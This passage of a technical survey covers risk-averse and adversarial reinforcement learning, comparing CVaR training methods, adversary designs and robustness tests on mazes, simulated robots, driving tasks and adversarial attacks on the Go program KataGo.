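1. Draw the conditions for a batch of episodes, such as the guard's presence and charge. In the maze, 20% of the batch comes from the original distribution and 80% from a sampler that the algorithm adjusts during training.
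2. Give each episode a weight equal to its original probability divided by its probability under the sampler. Limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5.
3. Run the current policy under those conditions.
4. Move the sampler towards the conditions of the worst episodes. In the maze, this means raising the guard's frequency and average charge if guarded episodes ended badly.
5. Update the policy with the CVaR gradient at a temporary level $\alpha'$, which starts at 100% and falls steadily to the target α over the first 80% of training.

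At $\alpha'$ = 100%, the agent learns from every episode, including the successful ones, and no tail barrier can be wider than 100%. The sampler is an adversary that acts only once per episode, before the episode begins. Drawing a share of episodes from the original distribution keeps other conditions in the training data, which may become dangerous as the policy changes. After the agent learned the detour, the guard no longer affected its return, and the sampler drifted back towards the original conditions.

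In the maze, neither component worked alone. With the sampler but no gradual schedule, the agent still did not notice the detour, and with only the schedule, it noticed the detour but came to prefer the short route. Judging by the returns in the table, the detour becomes the better choice when $\alpha'$ falls to around 70–75%, within the first quarter of training. The agent had to still be trying the detour at that point, but without the sampler it had stopped.

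Greenberg and colleagues say the schedule exposes the agent to successful strategies while the sampler preserves its risk aversion. But if the weights were exact, they would cancel out the extra hard episodes on average, and an update at $\alpha'$ = 100% would favour the short route, as ordinary training does. The limit of 1/5 on the weights probably adds some caution, because it leaves the most heavily oversampled episodes with too much influence. The sampler also provides more guarded crossings to learn from, which should make the gradient less noisy.

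The other two benchmarks have rarer dangers. In the Driving Game, a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds with a 0.7-second reaction delay. The leader picks a new action 20 times per episode, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so about 4% of episodes include an emergency stop. In the server task, the agent adjusts the number of servers every minute for an hour, and a sudden peak in demand occurs about once in 72 episodes.

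| Benchmark | CVaR level | CeSoR's CVaR result | CeSoR's mean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze | 5% | −7, against −63 for ordinary training and −32 for the CVaR gradient | 2, against 4 and −32 |
| Driving Game | 1% | Cost 28% lower than the baselines | Better than the CVaR gradient |
| Servers | 1% | Cost 44% lower than ordinary training and 17% lower than the CVaR gradient | Cost 7% higher than ordinary training and 33% lower than the CVaR gradient |

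In the Driving Game, the CVaR policy gradient, which optimizes CVaR directly, produced a worse CVaR than ordinary training. The agent trained with CeSoR kept a safer distance from the leader and avoided the rare collisions that the ordinarily trained agent had in the test.

The published confidence bands for the training curves come from resampling episodes, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The method also requires control over the conditions and a sensible choice of what to vary. In the server task, the sampler could change only how often peaks occurred and could not guarantee exactly one per episode. It had difficulty matching the worst 1%, and with one setting of its update rule it failed entirely.

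### An adversary that chooses training examples

*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi et al., 2019) describes a similar adversary for supervised learning. In its algorithm, AdaCVaR, a sampler learns to select the training examples with the highest losses, while the model learns to reduce its losses on them. The sampler receives losses only for the examples it selects, so it must balance returning to known hard examples against trying others.

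For a dataset of $N$ examples, CVaR at level α is the average loss on the worst $k=\alpha N$ examples. With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50, too many to track individually. AdaCVaR instead keeps one number per example and uses a k-determinantal point process, a compact way of assigning probabilities to sets of a fixed size.

No example's sampling probability can exceed $1/k$, which is 1/α times its original probability of $1/N$. The dual form of CVaR places the same limit on its adversary. Unlike CeSoR, AdaCVaR therefore doesn't correct for oversampling, because the oversampling turns an average into a CVaR.

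Blindness to success should be less of a problem here, because each labelled example comes with the right answer. A model that trains mostly on its mistakes still learns what it should have predicted, whereas an agent that hits the guard learns only that its route was bad and must find a better one itself.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that training on CVaR has another weakness, because it relies on an estimate of the loss distribution that is least accurate in the tail. Their method considers a set of plausible distributions around each prediction and guards against the worst one. The set is larger where similar training examples are scarce, so the method is more cautious there.

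### Keeping every episode

CeSoR needs to control the environment's randomness, which a robot in a real warehouse, for example, can't do. Some newer methods avoid this requirement by changing how the agent uses its episodes instead of which episodes it gets.

Mead and colleagues keep the whole batch but cap high returns, replacing each return $R$ with $\min(R,C)$ and maximising the average. They prove that this gives the best CVaR policy if the cap $C$ equals that policy's VaR. Of policies A and B, B has the better CVaR at α = 5%, and it always earns 4, so the right cap is 4. A's capped average is then 0.99 × 4 − 5 = −1.04, which is below B's 4. With a cap of 10, A's average would be 4.9, and the method would choose A instead.

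The right cap is unknown in advance, so the method estimates it from recent batches and sets a minimum to avoid flat tails. All six runs learned the detour in the maze without the 32-point limit, but the results depended on the minimum. Setting it at the theoretically correct cap led agents to the short route, probably because that route is easier to discover. A lower minimum left them indifferent to route length at first, which gave them time to find the detour. In a lunar landing task, finding a good minimum required first training an ordinary agent, which took about 400,000 extra steps.

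*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second learning signal to the CVaR policy gradient. Because CVaR is an average of VaRs, the method can use a step-by-step update for VaR that learns from all the data. A critic learns the quantiles of the return, and the policy follows a weighted mix of the CVaR and VaR gradients.

The researchers tested the new method with batches of only 20 episodes and ten random seeds per task. In a simpler guarded maze with α = 10%, the standard method had only two episodes to learn from at each update, and it failed. The capping method earned high returns but didn't always take the detour, even though the researchers gave it the correct cap. The new method quickly learned to take the detour. In a lunar landing task, it was also the only method that almost always landed on the safe side.

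These results are promising for learning from little data, but less so for rare, severe failures. The tests used CVaR at 10% or 20%, and the danger was random noise added to the reward. In the landing task, the noise averaged zero, so avoiding it didn't lower the average reward. Mead and colleagues had made their version harder by adding 70 points for landing on the risky side. Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of their comparison because it needs control over the randomness, so their results don't show which approach is better when a simulator allows that control.

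### Errors in estimating the tail

Even a method that uses all its data can estimate the tail badly. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, examine an agent that keeps a table of values and applies CVaR at each step. An inner loop estimates the VaR threshold $y$, and an outer loop uses it to update the values. For the worst 20% of losses, a sampled loss $x$ above the threshold gives the target

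$$y+\frac{x-y}{0.2}=5x-4y$$

If the estimate of $y$ is too low by one point, the target is too high by four. At the 5% level, it would be too high by 19. The outer loop then trains on the inflated target, which changes the losses the inner loop estimates next.

The remedy changes how the agent uses a fixed number of samples. It adjusts the step sizes to how often the agent has tried each action in each state, spreads the first 60% of the samples evenly across actions and then concentrates on the best ones. With 856,000 samples and 20 seeds, the average inconsistency between the learned values and the values implied by the training data fell by 85%, from 1.22 to 0.19. One change to the step sizes raised the inconsistency to 3.53 on its own and helped only when combined with another. There is no proof that the full procedure converges, and the test used a table of 27 states, which is far simpler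 than most control tasks.

### When caution becomes overcaution

Improving the worst outcomes usually lowers the average return somewhat. In the Guarded Maze, CeSoR's mean return was 2 points lower than that of ordinary training, but its CVaR was 56 points higher. In the server task, its average cost was 7% higher, but its cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% lower.

An agent is overcautious if another available policy would improve both its mean and its CVaR. The CVaR policy gradient kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR normally used five and added more when demand rose. CeSoR did better both on average and in the tail, so the extra servers did not add safety. In the maze, the agent that never reached the goal scored 34 points lower than CeSoR on average and 25 points lower in CVaR.

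This tends to happen when doing nothing gives a steady, tolerable return and success requires a strategy that the agent seldom trains on. In a betting game that Mead and colleagues used, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time has the highest average return but loses all the tokens in about 74% of games. Smaller bets can make a profit even in the bad games, yet the standard CVaR agent learned to bet nothing.

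CVaR can make such an agent look successful. Refusing to cross the maze raised CVaR from −63 to −32, which would look like a safety improvement if nobody checked whether the agent reached the goal. Comparing the trained agent with a policy that does nothing would reveal the problem.

It can be harder to tell whether learned caution is worthwhile when it brings a real benefit. Wu and colleagues tested their agent on 918 days of Bitcoin trading. It earned 23.6% and its largest fall from a peak was 6.5%, while buying and holding earned 35.4% with a largest fall of 52.2%. By one measure, the agent was hardly safer than keeping a fixed 20% of the money in Bitcoin, since the average loss over the worst 40% of days was 0.41% for the agent and 0.42% for the fixed holding. But the fixed holding earned only 11.3% and its largest fall was 12.6%, so the agent gained something from choosing when to take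 risks, at least in this market and period.

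## When does a more aggressive adversary make the agent worse?

An agent that trains only on its worst episodes can give up on the task, and an adversary can have the same effect by making every episode a bad one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) tested adversaries of different strengths by mixing each of the agent's actions with an adversary's, in proportions of $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Simulated robots trained with ε = 0.01 earned about as much as those trained without an adversary. With ε = 0.2, average returns fell sharply on some tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah.

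When the robots' mass changed, the agents trained at ε = 0.2 usually kept a larger share of their original return. But a larger share of a smaller return can still be a lower return, so they didn't necessarily perform better with the new mass. Between the two strengths, average returns mostly fell as ε rose, though not steadily.

A more aggressive adversary can make the agent worse in at least four ways. It may drive the agent into states where the agent learns nothing, push at full force all the time, make the task impossible, or destabilise training.

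### Falls that teach nothing

A walking robot learns little about walking if an adversary keeps pushing it while it lies on the ground. Wu and colleagues looked at 50,000 randomly chosen training steps from a robot learning to run under this kind of attack. In many of them, the robot's torso was low and far from upright, and it was hardly moving.

Their RACER method discourages this by making the adversary lose reward when the protagonist is in danger. A risk function $R(s)$ adds up several signs of danger in the robot's state $s$, and the adversary's reward is

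$$r_a=-(r+R(s)),\qquad R(s)=\sum_i\beta_i R_i(s_i)$$

Here $r$ is the protagonist's reward, $s_i$ is one feature of the state, $R_i$ measures how far that feature is beyond a threshold, and $\beta_i$ is its weight. For the walking robot, the $R_i$ terms measure how far the torso height is below 1.2, how far the robot leans from upright, and how far its speed is above 2.

Suppose the weights for height and lean are both 0.5. A robot lying flat with its torso at a height of 0.2 has a risk of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and earns no reward, so the adversary gets −1. If the robot stands upright but moves slowly and earns 0.2, the adversary gets −0.2. The adversary therefore scores higher when the robot is slow than when it falls, whereas a zero-sum adversary would score higher when it falls. With weights of 0.05, the adversary would get −0.1 for the fallen robot, so the fall would again score higher.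 RACER learns the weights during training, but Wu and colleagues do not report their final values.

The risk term depends on the robot's state, not the size of the push, so the adversary becomes gentler only by learning that hard pushes lead to falls or keep a fallen robot down. The speed threshold seems to work against making the adversary gentler. The task rewards running, so a fast robot already lowers the adversary's reward, and the risk term adds to its incentive to slow the robot down.

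Wu and colleagues compared three adversaries on Walker-Run, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to run. One weakened its attacks in dangerous states, one strengthened them there, and one did not adjust them for danger. Over five random seeds, weakening the attacks gave clearly higher and less variable returns than either alternative. Strengthening them destabilised training and lowered the final return.

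In the main experiment, the researchers froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The comparison included soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the agent's actions, and QARL, a curriculum method on which RACER builds:

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, not attacked | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
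| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, although its lead on Cartpole is negligible. It also scored higher under attack than SAC did without an attack. But the standard deviations across five seeds are large, and on Hopper RACER's is as large as its mean, so its consistent lead across tasks is more convincing than the size of any one gain.

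Wu and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Performance fell when they removed either the risk function or the penalty on disagreement between value networks, and it fell most when they removed both. The risk function mainly sped up early learning, while the penalty mainly made training steadier. A separate test of the penalty's size gave less clear evidence that it helps. Compared with no penalty, a coefficient of 0.0001 raised the mean on all four tasks, 0.001 lowered it on all four, and 0.01 raised it on all four. This pattern suggests that differences between training runs account for much of the effect.

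None of these results measures the tail. Wu and colleagues report average returns against new adversaries and across different masses and frictions, with standard deviations across seeds. They do not report fall rates, CVaR or low percentiles of returns across episodes. RACER may have reduced falls, since a robot that falls early is unlikely to earn a high return. It may also have produced robots that run faster but recover less well from rare stumbles, because they faced fewer attacks while off balance.

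### Always pushing at full strength

In a zero-sum game, if a strong push hurts the protagonist more than a weak one, the adversary will usually push as hard as its cap allows. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made a simulated car too cautious or left it stuck with a poor policy that it had learned early. The constant maximum disturbances were also so predictable that the car learned to counter them and handled others badly.

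The task was to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could alter the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. Ma and colleagues gave the adversary an extra reward $r_c$ for restraint:

$$r_a=-r+r_c$$

At each step, the adversary earned a bonus of 3 for keeping its steering disturbance below the maximum, and another 3 for doing the same with its acceleration disturbance. The game is called semi-competitive because the adversary can earn reward without hurting the driver. The idea is that a weak driver fails even under small disturbances, so the adversary can attack gently and keep the bonus. As the driver improves, stronger attacks become worth the lost bonus.

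Any disturbance below the maximum earns the full bonus, so an adversary with perfect control could push at 99%. But this adversary draws its disturbances from a normal distribution, so it earns the bonus more often if its average push is well below the maximum. If the standard deviation is 20% of the maximum, an average push at the maximum earns the bonus about half the time, while an average push at 60% earns it about 98% of the time.

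The size of the bonus also gives the adversary an incentive to keep the car on the road, which the paper does not discuss. The car can earn at most 3.5 per step, so an adversary that holds back gets at least −3.5 + 6 = 2.5 per step while the car stays on the road. Leaving the road ends the episode and gives the car −5, so the adversary gets at most 5 + 6 = 11, once. With more than a few steps left, the adversary earns more by letting the car continue. It would do best by keeping the car away from the centre of its lane without causing a crash, whereas Ma and colleagues describe the ideal adversary as one that causes failures with the smallest possible disturbance.

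The experiment compared five drivers. One trained without an adversary, and the other four each trained with a different combination of reward (zero-sum or semi-competitive) and training procedure (RARL or neural fictitious self-play). In neural fictitious self-play, each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of its opponent's latest version. Each test ran a driver 500 times and counted how often it left the road.

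Only the combination of the semi-competitive reward and fictitious self-play clearly improved safety. The driver trained with both never left the road under large random disturbances or when a new adversary trained against it. It was also safer than the ordinary driver when the researchers slowed the steering response or changed the distance between the axles, though its average reward was slightly lower. Most of the other adversarially trained drivers were less safe than the ordinary driver and had lower average reward when the car's physics changed.

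This is stronger evidence about failures than RACER's, because Ma and colleagues counted failures directly. It shows that adversarial training can raise the failure rate, and that correcting the adversary's reward may not be enough if the training procedure stays the same. However, the comparison appears to use only one trained network per method, so an unlucky training run could explain some of the poor results.

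### Tasks that no policy could solve

An adversary that earns $-r$ has as much incentive to cause an unavoidable failure as one that a better driver could have avoided. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the protagonist had to join a highway from a ramp while the adversary controlled the acceleration of a car in the main lane. After about 20 training rounds, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter. The protagonist then drove to the end of the ramp and crashed in every episode, and its return stayed at the lowest possible value.

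PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020) avoids this by rewarding the adversary for regret, the gap between the best possible return and the protagonist's return. It uses a second agent's return to estimate the best possible return.

Suppose the adversary can choose among three traffic situations:

| Situation | Best possible return | Protagonist's return | Zero-sum reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open lane | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 |
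| Narrow gap | 8 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Blocked lane | −5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

A zero-sum adversary blocks the lane, and the protagonist can learn nothing from that. An adversary rewarded for regret chooses the narrow gap instead, because the protagonist could score six points more there. Once the protagonist learns to score 7 in the gap, the regret falls from 6 to 1, and the adversary has to look for another weakness.

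Huang and colleagues turn this into a scale with a weight ρ between 0 and 1. The adversary maximises

$$\rho\,(-\text{protagonist's return})+(1-\rho)\,(\text{best possible return})$$

At ρ = 1, this is the zero-sum reward. At ρ = 0.5, it is half the regret, so the adversary makes the same choices as it would with the full regret. At ρ = 0, the adversary provides the easiest environment. In the table, it chooses the open lane for ρ below about 0.22, the narrow gap between 0.22 and 0.65, and the blocked lane above 0.65.

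In the highway experiment, ρ = 0.5 kept the task difficult but solvable. The protagonist learned to enter the main lane and then move directly to the far lane, away from the other car. Huang and colleagues tested it against cars that varied in aggressiveness, using five trained policies and 48 episodes for each. The protagonist earned much higher and more consistent returns than drivers trained without an adversary or with a zero-sum one.

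The weight ρ mattered a lot in a second task, where a simulated lunar lander had to cope with delays before its engines responded to commands. A weight of 0 gave no robustness, 0.4 and 0.5 produced robust landers, and both 0.6 and 1 made them too cautious. An automatic method for setting ρ did about as well as the best fixed values.

Regret is useful for rare failures because it directs training towards avoidable ones. Suppose an adversary raises policy A's crash probability from 1% to 2%. A's average return falls to −0.2, while policy B still earns 4, so the regret is 4.2. But the estimate depends on the second agent. If that agent has not learned to avoid a particular crash either, the estimated regret is zero, and the adversary ignores a dangerous but solvable situation. Regret is also usually a difference between averages, so it gives little weight to a crash that stays rare under attack.

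Researchers also use "regret" for a different quantity. *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a policy's return without an adversary minus its return with one. The protagonist tries to keep this difference small, whereas PAIRED's adversary looks for environments where the protagonist does worse than another agent. A car that never moves could have zero regret under this definition, even though its regret under PAIRED's could be large. The paper therefore also describes ways to balance regret against returns.

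The highway example shows why the number of successful attacks can be misleading. Attacks changed the actions of a driver trained with an earlier method, RADIAL, only 5% of the time, but its score fell from above 22 to about 4. They changed the actions of one of the new drivers 60% of the time, and it still scored about 20. Training that makes attacks less likely to succeed can leave the agent unable to cope when one does.

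### Attacks without a limit

The same trade-off has an exact solution in linear systems with quadratic costs. Suppose a controller has to hold a machine at position zero. At each step, the controller's correction $u_t$, random noise $w_t$ and the adversary's push $\delta_t$ change the position:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t+\delta_t$$

The controller's cost per step is $x_t^2+u_t^2$. The adversary gains this amount but pays a penalty of $\gamma^2\delta_t^2$. According to *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, its best push is a fixed multiple of the position that the machine would otherwise reach. In this one-dimensional example, the multiple is

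$$\frac{P}{\gamma^2-P}$$

Here $P$ measures how much a displacement costs when both sides play their best, and it rises as the penalty falls. The game has a finite value only if $P$ is smaller than $\gamma^2$. Solving the equations for this machine, with a noise variance of 1, gives the following results:

| Penalty $\gamma^2$ | Adversary's multiple | Share of the displacement corrected per step | Cost with noise but no adversary |
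|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0 | 62% | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 67% | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 76% | 1.67 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 88% | 1.81 |
| 2.1 | 15 | 97% | 1.94 |
| 2 | No limit | – | – |

Designing a controller against a mild adversary barely worsens its performance under normal conditions. As the penalty on the adversary's pushes falls toward 2, the controller has to prepare for enormous pushes and corrects nearly the whole displacement at every step. Its cost under normal conditions is then about 20% higher than that of a controller designed without an adversary. At a penalty of 2 or less, a larger push always gains the adversary more than it loses to the penalty, and no controller can keep the value of the game finite.

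The paper's bounds predict that the extra ordinary cost falls roughly as $1/\gamma^4$. In this example, doubling $\gamma^2$ from 10 to 20 cuts it to about a quarter. The bounds also show that the extra cost is smaller for machines whose controllers can easily steer them in every direction.

A penalty that limits the adversary against the best controller may still be too weak during training. Suppose an early controller corrects only 30% of the displacement. A steady push of size δ then holds the machine at about 3.3δ, and the controller's loss is about 12.1δ² per step. After a penalty of 4δ², the adversary has a net gain of 8.1δ² per step, which grows the harder it pushes. Against the best controller, the same adversary would push with only 0.78 times the displacement.

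Training first without an adversary does not necessarily solve this. The best controller for undisturbed conditions incurs a loss of 3.6δ² per step under a steady push, so an adversary with a penalty of 3 could still exploit that controller without limit, even though the game at that penalty has a solution. Introducing the adversary late, as RARARL does, can therefore help the protagonist learn the task without preparing it for a strong adversary.

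Capping the force of each push, as RARL does, rules out infinite attacks. But the adversary still gains more with every increase in force, so it ends up at the cap, as Ma and colleagues found.

### Making the adversary more skilled over time

One way to protect an unprepared protagonist is to start with a clumsy adversary. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, do this in QARL by controlling how reliably the adversary picks its best attack. If $J(s,b)$ is the protagonist's expected return after the adversary takes action $b$ in state $s$, the adversary chooses that action with a probability proportional to

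$$e^{-J(s,b)/\tau}$$

The number τ is called the temperature. Suppose the adversary can choose between a harmless push and one that lowers the return by 10. It picks the harmful push 52% of the time at a temperature of 100, 73% at 10, and almost always at 1. Game theorists call this bounded rationality, because the player tends towards good choices without always making the best one.

QARL starts the adversary at a high temperature, so it acts nearly at random, and lowers the temperature in small steps. Each step must keep the protagonist's estimated return above a threshold, which was 5 for a hopping task. If the protagonist is performing poorly, the adversary stops improving or becomes more random again.

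Reddi and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated control tasks. The table shows average changes relative to SAC:

| Training method | Return against a new adversary | Return under changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noisy updates (MixedNE-LD) | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Strength raised on a fixed schedule (CAT) | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force raised automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
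| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

In the first column, most adversarial training methods score below SAC when they face an adversary. But Reddi and colleagues may have scored SAC without an attack, as Wu and colleagues did when they followed QARL's set-up and built on its code. If so, the losses partly reflect the attack itself rather than damage from training. The second column is easier to interpret because no method faced an adversary in that test. Most methods improved on SAC there, and QARL improved the most.

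Automatically raising the adversary's maximum force is a useful comparison for QARL, which raises the adversary's skill instead, because both methods adjust to the protagonist's progress in much the same way. Raising force did worse than QARL in both tests. This may be because a clumsy adversary with full force still occasionally pushes hard, while a skilled adversary with little force can only push weakly. Under QARL, the protagonist would therefore meet strong disturbances early, but seldom several in a row.

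The difference between RARL and QARL was clearest with a four-legged robot in a maze, where the adversary could blow wind across part of the route. RARL settled on a poor policy, while QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others. QARL's robot still reached the goal when the wind was four times as strong as in training. Like most of the other results, these tests do not show how often a trained robot fails under normal conditions.

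### Adjusting strength at each step

Liu and colleagues' method, A2P, adjusts ε during training instead of fixing it in advance. It measures the distance between the protagonist's action and the adversary's, and compares it with a running average. In the published formula, ε rises when the two actions are closer than usual and falls when they are further apart. The written explanation describes the reverse, with weaker attacks when the actions are close. The formula makes more sense as a safeguard, because it reduces the adversary's influence when the adversary's action would change the protagonist's behaviour the most.

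On four simulated robots, with five seeds each, A2P's training returns were close to those of SAC and better than those with a fixed ε. Across 121 combinations of mass and friction, it usually had higher average returns than both. It was also more robust than a version that picked ε at random. So adapting the attack strength can recover much of the average return lost to strong attacks, at least on these tasks. But the distance between two actions is only a rough guide to danger. For example, it doesn't distinguish an open field from a narrow bridge, which RACER's risk function could do if its designer included the distance to the edge.

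### Anticipating the adversary's reply

Even a well-matched adversary can cause instability if each player responds only to the other's current behaviour. Suppose a driver would gain 2 points by moving closer to the left wall, but the adversary would respond by pushing left, making the driver lose 5. An ordinary update is based only on the gain, so the driver moves left. The adversary then adapts, and the driver has to move back.

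Huang and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and takes the follower's reply into account. The protagonist is the leader because its policy is fixed before it meets the disturbances of real use. With θ for the protagonist's parameters, ψ for the adversary's, and $f$ for the protagonist's expected return, its update follows

$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}$$

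The first term is the ordinary update. The second estimates how the adversary would change its attack in response and how much that would matter. In the example, the two terms are +2 and −5, so the driver stays where it is.

On the lunar lander, Huang and colleagues kept the adversary's reward at ρ = 0.5 and changed only the training procedure. The Stackelberg update gave steadier training and less variable results than alternating updates or three adversary updates per protagonist update. But it takes a lot of computation, because its second term needs second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of parameters. The experiments used small networks, so they don't show whether the method is practical for large ones.

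### Should an adversary back off from danger?

RACER and RARARL seem to support opposite adversary designs. RACER's adversary loses reward when the protagonist is in danger, while RARARL's gains a bonus for seeking uncertain outcomes. Each design did better than ordinary adversaries in its own experiments, but those experiments differed in ways that could explain the difference.

RARARL's adversary entered training late and acted rarely, so the driver already had some skill and had time to correct each disturbance. RACER's adversary could push at every step, and a fallen robot might spend much of a 500-step episode on the ground. There is more reason to limit an adversary like that. The evaluations also differed, since Pan and colleagues measured catastrophes and Wu and colleagues measured average returns. A method could easily improve one without improving the other.

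RARARL's adversary also seeks uncertainty rather than danger, so it would get little bonus for keeping down a robot that has already fallen a thousand times. A car sliding towards a wall for the first time is in a state that is both dangerous and uncertain. The two methods differ here, and the right choice probably depends on whether the protagonist can still recover. Attacks during a recoverable slide teach it something useful, but after the crash they waste training time.

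The Walker-Run comparison favours making the adversary less aggressive when the aim is a high average return on that task. It is weak evidence about rare failures, because the robots that did best may have had less practice at recovering under pressure. RARARL's results are also weak evidence that a more aggressive adversary helps, because Pan and colleagues never tested the risk-seeking adversary separately from the risk-averse protagonist.

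An experiment that could distinguish between them would use one task and one protagonist, and vary only the adversary. Three versions of the adversary would attack more weakly, equally strongly, or more strongly in dangerous states than elsewhere, and each would be tested with and without a bonus for uncertainty. All versions would need the same total attack budget, because otherwise the adversary that attacks more weakly in dangerous states might produce a better agent only by attacking less overall. The researchers should repeat the comparison with early and late entry, and use a separately trained agent to identify which dangerous states still allow a recovery.

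They would then count falls or crashes over many ordinary episodes, and over some that start in trouble the protagonist can still recover from. If backing off produced fewer failures in both tests, RACER's advice would hold for rare failures as well as for average return. If it raised the average return but left the protagonist worse at recovering, the adversary should keep attacking until recovery is no longer possible.

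## How can one tell whether rare failures have become rarer?

Few papers on adversarial training count falls or crashes over ordinary episodes. Pinto and colleagues reported average rewards, and Pan and colleagues reported an average catastrophe penalty. Researchers also use the word "robust" for results from quite different tests, so they can call an agent robust even if it doesn't have fewer rare failures.

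### Three tests of a trained agent

One can test an agent against the adversary it trained with, against held-out adversaries, or under ordinary conditions of use. Only testing under ordinary conditions gives the failure rate, which is the probability that a defined catastrophe occurs in an episode.

An agent that scores well against its training adversary may have learned only to counter that adversary's particular behaviour, and may be no safer against other adversaries or in ordinary use.

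A car could also do well against every adversary researchers try and still crash as often as before. If the adversaries can only nudge the steering, but ordinary crashes happen because the brakes overheat on long descents, the training doesn't address the cause of those crashes. Fixing the brakes would lower the crash rate, but an adversary may still be able to steer the car into a wall with five well-timed nudges.

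Which test matters most depends on how people will use the agent. Someone who plays a Go program for money can look for a weakness and exploit it in every game, even if it never comes up in ordinary play. The wind that hits a delivery robot isn't chosen to make it fail, so the robot's ordinary failure rate matters more. Held-out adversaries can still reveal weaknesses that ordinary testing would take years to find. But one can't work out the robot's ordinary failure rate from their success rate without knowing how often the same disturbances occur in ordinary use.

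### Swapping adversaries between training runs

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested how much an agent's score depends on which adversary it faces. In their example, a robot walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north at every step, and it may become unstable when the wind stops.

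Making the adversary's actions random doesn't help much. A standard adversary network draws the wind force from a normal distribution around one preferred value. If the spread is narrow, the robot can counter that value, and if it is wide, the robot can rely on the wind cancelling out over time. In both cases, the robot fails to learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

Their method, robustness via adversary populations (RAP), therefore trains several adversaries with different random starting parameters and picks one at random at the start of each episode. The protagonist learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it takes part in. The adversaries aren't rewarded for differing from one another, but if the protagonist specialises against one of them, another can earn more reward by attacking differently. Each adversary adds its own commands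 to the protagonist's motor commands, up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum.

For the swap test, the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and then paired each protagonist with adversaries from the other runs, for 20 episodes per pairing. Protagonists trained against one adversary scored well against it and very poorly against adversaries from any other run. Protagonists trained against three generally did well against all of them. (The paper gives these scores only in a figure.)

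The result for single adversaries counts strongly against training with only one, because the swapped-in adversaries had the same powers as the original ones and had never trained against the protagonists they beat. The result for three adversaries is more ambiguous because the total amount of training was the same, so each adversary had only about a third of the practice and may simply have been weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this and look for reassurance in tests with changed physics.

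In those tests, some parts of the robot's body had high friction and others had low friction, in eight combinations that the researchers had not used to choose their settings. The table shows average returns over ten seeds. The last column is for agents that trained without an adversary but with random changes in mass and friction:

| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
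| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries instead of a single one helped a lot on Hopper, somewhat on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant, a four-legged robot. Using more than three adversaries did not improve Hopper's results further, perhaps because each then had too little practice.

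On Hopper, training with three adversaries and training with random physics gave nearly the same average score, but random physics had a far better worst result. The robot trained with three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240 on five of the eight combinations but only about 600 on the other three, barely more than the roughly 550 of a robot trained without an adversary. The robot trained with random physics scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight, though it had an advantage because its training had included changes in friction.

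These are all average returns, so even the full set of tests doesn't show how often the robots fell.

### Go programs that keep losing to new opponents

Results are easier to interpret in the board game Go, where each game ends in a win or a loss and an adversary can attack only with legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2022 paper, introduced an adversary that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring's safety incorrectly, although human players easily learn to defend it. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

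*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of training Go programs against this attack. KataGo chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The original adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

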